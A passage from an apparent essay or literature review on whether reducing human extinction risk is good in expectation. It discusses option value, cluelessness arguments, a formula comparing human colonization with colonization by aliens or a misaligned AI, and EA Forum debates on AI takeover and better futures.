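Later agents could use better information to decide whether to colonize, but this option value may not remove the need for such guesses. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's made-up example, it raised the average value of colonization only from −3.75 to −1.25, because indifferent agents would colonize anyway, so the outcome valued at −100 remained possible.

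The average is still negative, and the choice makes little difference to how optimistic someone needs to be. Without it, colonization has positive expected value only if the chance that good agents control the future exceeds about 54%. With it, the threshold is about 51%.

The paper also models a future whose value has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and finds an option value of 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, agents who always chose correctly would add about 0.22, so 0.07 is about a third of the greatest possible benefit. To gain any of it, future agents would need good values, accurate forecasts and enough coordination to stop any group from leaving.

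*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from a master's thesis in philosophy, sorts futures by whether people can change course and whether they are motivated to do so for moral reasons. Option value exists only where people are both able and motivated, but such people would probably make the future good anyway.

Anthis objects that the argument from option value is circular. Pessimists doubt that humanity will use its options well, so optimists cannot answer them by assuming that it will. This is a good objection to using option value to reassure people who distrust future agents. It is weaker against people who expect their descendants to be wise and are unsure only which moral view is right. Anthis acknowledges that someone could trust humans and still be pessimistic because of forces such as evolution or aliens. Anthis also objects that survival closes options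 too, because a civilization that has sent self-copying probes into space may have no way to call them back.

### Adding up the arguments

Anthis tries to consider all of these arguments together in a list of six for a positive value and six for a negative one. Four on each side have a counterpart on the other. Historical progress pairs with historical harms, and good intentions with harmful ones. Evolution can favour altruism but also produces suffering, and beings who can suffer may or may not have the power to protect themselves. The other two arguments for a positive value are cooperation and the possible discovery of moral truths. The other two for a negative value are threats and people's tendency to stay unhappy as they grow richer.

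Anthis's scores for all the arguments add up to −7. If each score is instead treated as an exponent of two, so that a score of 10 counts as 1,024, the total is −410. The choice of scale can also change the sign. For example, three arguments scored +3 and one scored −8 would add up to +1 on the linear scale, but to 8 + 8 + 8 − 256 = −232 on the exponential one. This is why Anthis's totals ranged from highly negative to weakly positive, depending on the method.

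Commenters reached different totals. Mauricio argued that Anthis had counted some evidence twice, because the historical record also supports the separate arguments about intentions and cooperation, and found that correcting this gave a much more optimistic result. Jamie Harris entered new scores, got a total close to zero, and noted that everyone's scores differed wildly. The average at a meetup where Anthis presented the work was about −10. Anthis replied to Mauricio that the sign of the total is easy to flip, which is one reason to conclude only that the value is not highly positive.

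Anthis and Brauner had already discussed the problem in comments on the 2018 essay. Brauner wrote that the claim that future agents are unlikely to value what we disvalue is not very strong on its own, and gave three other arguments. The one Brauner considered most important was that survivors might relieve suffering already in the universe. That argument depends on the 20%, 25% and 40-to-1 guesses. The other two were that catastrophes short of extinction could have bad long-term effects, and that other civilizations might do worse than humans. Anthis worried in reply that many people in effective altruism rely on the claim about future agents' values without examining other arguments.

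### Can judgment calls settle the sign?

In a 2025 post, Jim Buhler argued that judgment calls like these are suspicious. People can learn to make good intuitive estimates when they often find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but nobody has had that feedback on forecasts about the next billion years.

DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) goes further than the 2021 critique. It summarizes an argument from unawareness, which means being unable to list or clearly picture many of an action's possible consequences. We cannot assume that these unknown consequences cancel out, and we have no principled way to weigh them against each other. DiGiovanni concludes that, from an impartial point of view, it may be indeterminate which of two actions has better expected consequences.

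Suppose someone considers every ratio from 10 to 1 up to 40 to 1 reasonable and has no grounds for favouring any of them. The net effect in the relief estimate then ranges from −5.5% to +2.4%. If the person averaged these results, the sign would depend on weights they have no reason to choose. DiGiovanni would have this person suspend judgment instead of picking a best guess.

For its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum invited objections to this argument. One entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, examines the premise that we can prefer one action to another only if we have reason to think that an ideal judge, able to add up every consequence, would rate it higher. It points out that we may be able to infer this judge's verdict without adding up the consequences ourselves. That could help where some indirect sign has a record of success,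 but no such record exists for the value of space colonization.

Another reply, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that no clear line separates decisions we understand well enough to trust our best guess from decisions we do not. In a contrived case, such as a button certain to cause overall catastrophe, we can surely tell which choice is better. This is a good objection to the claim that nobody can ever compare actions impartially. But some cases can be clear even when the line is not, and whether to reduce extinction risk seems to be a clear case of a decision we do not understand well enough. Informed people disagree about whether the value of humanity's survival is positive or negative, and the answer changes with how much moral weight insects are given or what share of resources we guess altruists will control.

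These judgments can still help people form their own best guess and see which assumptions it depends on, but they cannot establish whether reducing extinction risk is good or bad in expectation so firmly that others would be unreasonable to disagree. DiGiovanni's argument applies equally to work on s-risks, so it doesn't favor pessimists. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni looks for a way to keep acting by setting aside the considerations that give no verdict. Without some such method, people who accept the argument from unawareness lose the impartial case both for preventing extinction and for preferring something else.

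## What would happen without humanity, and what follows for AI-risk work

Someone who is pessimistic about the future can still support human survival if whoever colonized space in humanity's place would do even worse. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which may be long enough for another species to build a technological civilization.

### A model of other colonizers

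In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz turn this question into a formula. Let V be the value that human colonization would create and D the disvalue, so that its expected value is V − D. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the alternative:

- p is the chance that others colonize space if humanity dies out. A lower p can also allow for latecomers reaching less of it.
- r compares the others' ratio of value to disvalue with the human ratio. At r = 0.5, their ratio is half as good.
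- a is the total amount of value and disvalue they create, as a share of the human total.

The others' ratio is then rV/D, and their value and disvalue add up to a(V + D). Solving these two equations gives:

*Value of colonization by others = a(V + D) × (rV − D) / (rV + D)*

Multiplying this by p gives the expected value of extinction, and subtracting the result from V − D gives the value of survival. If D is larger than V, the formula always gives a negative number, so anyone pessimistic about humans must also be pessimistic about the others. An optimist about humans could be optimistic or pessimistic about the others.

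The table sets r, a and p to 0.5. These numbers are invented, and the results are not the essay's own estimates.

| Value and disvalue of human colonization | Human colonization | Colonization by others | Value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 and 52 | −4 | −18.4 | +5.2 |
| 40 and 60 | −20 | −25 | −7.5 |
| 0 and 52 | −52 | −26 | −39 |

The mild pessimist in the first row should support survival, but the stronger pessimist in the second should not. With these settings, the answer changes when value makes up about 45% of the human total.

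By DiGiovanni's simpler test, a pessimist should favour survival only if colonization by others would be more than 1/p times as bad as human colonization. At p = 0.5, it must be more than twice as bad. It is 4.6 times as bad in the first row, mainly because the value of the human future there is so close to zero, and only 1.25 times as bad in the second.

The third row describes someone who gives happiness no value. The others' value is then zero too, and their disvalue is a times the human disvalue, so x equals a and cannot exceed 1. Since 1/p is never below 1, survival cannot pass the test. The argument therefore fails for the people most worried about suffering, unless they compare the two civilizations differently. Suppose they first measure happiness and suffering in neutral units, and the others create the same total as humans would, but with half the ratio of happiness to suffering.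 Humans would create 48 units of happiness and 52 of suffering, and the others about 32 and 68. Someone who cares only about suffering would then favour survival if p were above about 0.76.

### Would others come, and would they be worse?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect others to do worse because our reflected preferences probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain. Several people who read a draft disagreed, expecting their own reflected preferences not to depend on anything specifically human. DiGiovanni finds evidence on both sides. Humans have extended moral concern beyond their own tribes, but they have also built factory farms, committed genocides and shown more planned aggression than other primates. Other evolved species would probably care about spreading life as much as humans do. With only one civilization to study, nobody can tell whether humans are better or worse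 than average.

The value of p is just as uncertain. Some explanations of why we see no aliens imply that life like ours is extremely rare, while models by Robin Hanson and Lukas Finnveden imply that other civilizations would probably colonize our region. In a post for the Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), Maxime Riché argues that other civilizations would recover at least 84% of the cosmic resources humanity would have used. If we use 0.84 for p, the stronger pessimist's total rises from −7.5 to +1.

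But Riché presents the figure as a challenge to prioritizing extinction risk, which it is for optimists. Someone who values human colonization at +20, and expects other colonizers to do equally well with whatever they recover, should value survival at only 20 − 16.8 = +3.2. So if other colonizers are likely, pessimists may have reason to support human survival, but optimists have less reason to prioritize it.

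The formula also assumes that only one of the two civilizations will exist, but humans might survive and meet the other. Pilz and colleagues mention wars between civilizations and blackmail that involves simulated suffering. A commenter on *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* adds that humans might enslave aliens or be enslaved by them, citing European colonialism as a precedent. Such conflicts would make survival worse than the formula implies, though nobody in the dispute estimates by how much.

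### Misaligned AI as the other colonizer

A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably colonize space itself, and it would not need millions of years to evolve first. This puts p close to 1. The result of DiGiovanni's test then depends only on whether colonization by the AI would be worse than colonization under human control.

With p = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the stronger pessimist's total is −20 + 25 = +5. However, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might create few minds. If it created 30% as much value and disvalue as humans instead of 50%, its colonization would be worth −15. The total would then be −20 + 15 = −5, and the pessimist would again prefer extinction. The answer depends on how many suffering minds an indifferent AI would find useful.

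Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that, on nearly all moral views, colonization guided by human values would be better than colonization by an AI with arbitrary ones. They think this gives pessimists in particular a reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, generally views work against extinction unfavourably but also makes an exception for alignment. Gloor thinks alignment work is probably good by the standards of people who mainly want to avoid very bad outcomes, especially if researchers take certain precautions.

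DiGiovanni was less sure in 2021. He pointed readers to Brian Tomasik's essay on AI and future suffering, and very tentatively suggested that misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans. The red team also allows that, on some suffering-focused views, an AI without consciousness that ended all life on Earth might be better than humans who spread suffering through the galaxy. By 2026, DiGiovanni thought such comparisons might have no determinate answer, so the 2021 guess should not count as a settled position. Tomasik withdrew support from work on risks other than AI, but this was not an endorsement of alignment.

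The case for preventing extinction from other causes also depends on AI, because people who survive a pandemic may later build a misaligned system. Suppose a pessimist values a future under human control at −10, one under misaligned AI at −30, and the empty universe they expect if a pandemic kills everyone at 0. They also think survivors have an even chance of losing control of AI. For this pessimist, preventing an AI takeover is worth +20, but preventing the pandemic is worth −20, the average of the two futures that could follow. For an optimist who values human control at +100 but shares the other assumptions, the figures are +130 and +35. Both have more reason to work on alignment than on pandemics, if each kind of work is equally likely to succeed.

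Pilz adds that humans may be more likely than the average species to create misaligned AI. If so, he thinks it might be better for aliens or a later species on Earth to colonize space instead. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly consider whether intelligent ants might coordinate better than humans, but warn that such specific judgments are not very reliable.

### Catastrophes that humanity survives

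Catastrophes that people would survive are much more likely than extinction, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz think preventing them adds as much as 50% to the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. For example, if such catastrophes were ten times as likely as extinction and each did a twentieth as much long-term damage, the extra benefit would be 50%.

The damage would come from what survivors did next. For example, scarcity or war could push them into an arms race over advanced AI. Nick Beckstead argues that the current period of social progress is unusually promising by historical standards and that we hardly understand its causes, so we cannot be confident it would resume. Paul Christiano is more hopeful, and thinks a rebuilt civilization would recover most of its potential to do good.

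The 50% figure is a share of the benefit of avoiding extinction, which pessimists may not consider a benefit, so they cannot add it to their own totals. They would need a separate estimate of how much additional suffering would follow a catastrophe.

DiGiovanni points out that these catastrophes might also slightly reduce the chance that humanity ever develops space colonization technology, which is an advantage on suffering-focused views. DiGiovanni still considers it potentially promising to prevent the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation. Tomasik worries that some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, have a substantial chance of causing complete extinction relative to their chance of causing only conflict and disorder. Work against them would then provide less of the side benefit pessimists want.

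DiGiovanni's more general objection is that many people choose to work on certain risks because they are especially likely to kill everyone, so their projects will rarely be the best way to prevent smaller catastrophes. The 50% estimate also does not apply to misaligned AI, because Brauner and Grosse-Holz think misaligned AI is more likely to cause extinction than a catastrophe that people would survive.

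The same objection applies to the benefits for peace and coordination. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these benefits to be smaller for narrowly targeted projects than for broad ones. DiGiovanni accepts that they make extinction-risk work more valuable, but argues that people who mainly want more cooperation should usually promote it directly. Work on s-risks often promotes cooperation too, so this benefit gives little reason to prefer work on extinction risk.

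### Why pessimists should not try to cause extinction

DiGiovanni argues that even if survival has negative expected value, people should not try to make extinction more likely. Such attempts could discredit the cause of reducing suffering, and so be counterproductive even for someone who thought extinction would be good in principle. They would also violate the duty to cooperate with people who have different values. Moral uncertainty and common sense count against them as well.

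Actions that raise extinction risk may also raise the risk of catastrophes that people survive. Such a catastrophe could leave a more violent civilization that can still colonize space. A pessimist who expects this has reason to oppose those actions even without a moral rule against killing.

DiGiovanni also distinguishes causing extinction from declining to work against it. Most duty-based moral views forbid causing extinction, but they do not require everyone to spend their spare money and time preventing it. David Pearce thinks it is not "ethically fruitful" even to contemplate destroying civilization, because we do not yet know how much suffering our descendants could relieve.

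### How confident were the critics?

The five members of the red team end their post with their own probabilities that reducing extinction risk is positive in expectation. Pilz gives 95% for extinction from AI and 75% for other causes, because the value of reducing those other risks depends on whether humanity solves alignment. Jac Liew gives 55%, assuming classical utilitarianism, Hasan Asim gives 50%, and another author, identified only by initials, gives 85%. Most had not studied these topics until about a month earlier, and Pilz warns that he is not yet well calibrated.

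Bergman concludes that preventing asteroid impacts or supervolcano eruptions may be a poor use of resources or even harmful, since this work has few of the side benefits of work on AI or pandemics. Bergman bases this on the gap between 30% for reducing extinction risk alone and 75% for the work people actually do.

Bergman multiplies 70% by 75% to estimate a 52.5% chance that preventing these events is bad while actual work on AI and pandemics is good. This wrongly treats the two judgments as independent. If the side effects are good, as Bergman thinks, then work that would be good without them is also good with them. The 30% chance that prevention is good is then part of the 75% chance that the work is good, which leaves a 45% chance that prevention is bad but the work is good. The correction does not affect Bergman's main point, that someone can doubt the value of survival and still support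 most current work against extinction.

### Does an AI takeover count as extinction?

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether additional work should go to preventing "our" extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. The organizers defined "our" to include all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include AI. Under that definition, it would not count as "our" extinction if an AI killed every human and then spread through space.

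This definition led people with similar priorities to vote in opposite directions. One voter who thought risks from AI deserved the most attention disagreed with the statement, reasoning that preventing a takeover mostly improves futures in which "we" survive. Another ignored the definition, counted a takeover as extinction and agreed fairly strongly. The organizers published the final vote only as an image, in *Best of*, but even with an exact count, readers could infer little about what voters wanted to work on.

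Estimates of the risk also varied with the definition. One participant put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century well below 1%, because AI systems would probably outlive us. Another put the risk at about 90% without a global ban on building superintelligent AI, partly because they did not think AI successors would matter morally. The organizers considered counting only AI with moral value as survivors. A critic replied that this would build a disputed moral judgment into the question, and asked how to count an AI if only a small component of it mattered morally.

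The philosopher William MacAskill, who took part, proposed separating human extinction from total extinction. The two can differ in value. In one participant's example, an AI takeover would be worse than the earlier death of all life on Earth, because aliens with values closer to ours had about an even chance of colonizing most of the region the AI would take.

### What to work on

Alignment is the most widely supported option, but it does not remove every s-risk. The people who control an aligned AI might still mistreat digital minds, or provoke a rival into threatening to torture beings they care about. Bergman therefore recommends looking for alignment research that reduces s-risks more than mainstream work does. If researchers found a way to stop AI from causing suffering but not from killing everyone, Bergman's main reason for supporting work on reducing extinction risk would disappear.

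The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda is about cooperation between AI systems, and this research addresses such threats directly. It could matter even if alignment succeeds, because threats work best against agents who care about others.

Several participants in the 2025 debate favoured work on digital minds, such as finding out which systems can suffer and designing political institutions that protect them. Such work could greatly improve the future with little effect on extinction risk. Others doubted that anyone today can achieve much this way, or feared locking in present values before people know enough to choose well.

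MacAskill (2025) makes a broader case for improving the future in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a series from the research organization Forethought. He puts this work in "the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. He thinks improving the future is a larger and more neglected problem than survival, but probably harder to make progress on. He models the value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we do.

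If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilization would achieve 10% of the best possible value, the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Removing all risk to survival raises it to 10%, while doubling the quality of the future raises it to 16%. If the future would be bad, with a value of −10%, removing the risk lowers the expected value from −8% to −10%, while making the future half as bad raises it to −4%. Optimists and pessimists who agree on what counts as an improvement can therefore both support improving the future. But someone with a strongly suffering-focused view would care little about making a happy civilization happier. The model also gives futures without survival a value near zero, which would be wrong if other colonizers took humanity's place.

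Brauner and Grosse-Holz think preventing a particular disaster this century is easier than improving values in a way that lasts millions of years. They allow an exception if civilization will soon make its goals permanent. One participant in the 2025 debate thought this was more likely this century than total extinction, perhaps through institutions enforced by AI. If so, there may be little time left to influence those goals. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also treats the chance that events in our lifetimes will have permanent effects as one of the main uncertainties, and argues that many projects rival reducing existential risk in expected value.

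*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes people concerned with the far future turning from human extinction towards dangers such as extreme concentrations of power, but finds surprisingly little written justification for the change. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) credits Forethought's essays with changing the author's mind about what to work on. This is weak independent support, since the author now works for Forethought.

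The Forum returned to part of this question in March 2026, when Tremlett (2026), in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, proposed debating whether a world in which AI goes well for humans will, by default, also go well for other sentient beings. If so, ordinary alignment work already does much of what people worried about s-risks want. If not, an AI that faithfully carries out human wishes could treat digital minds as farmers now treat chickens, and preventing that would take separate work.
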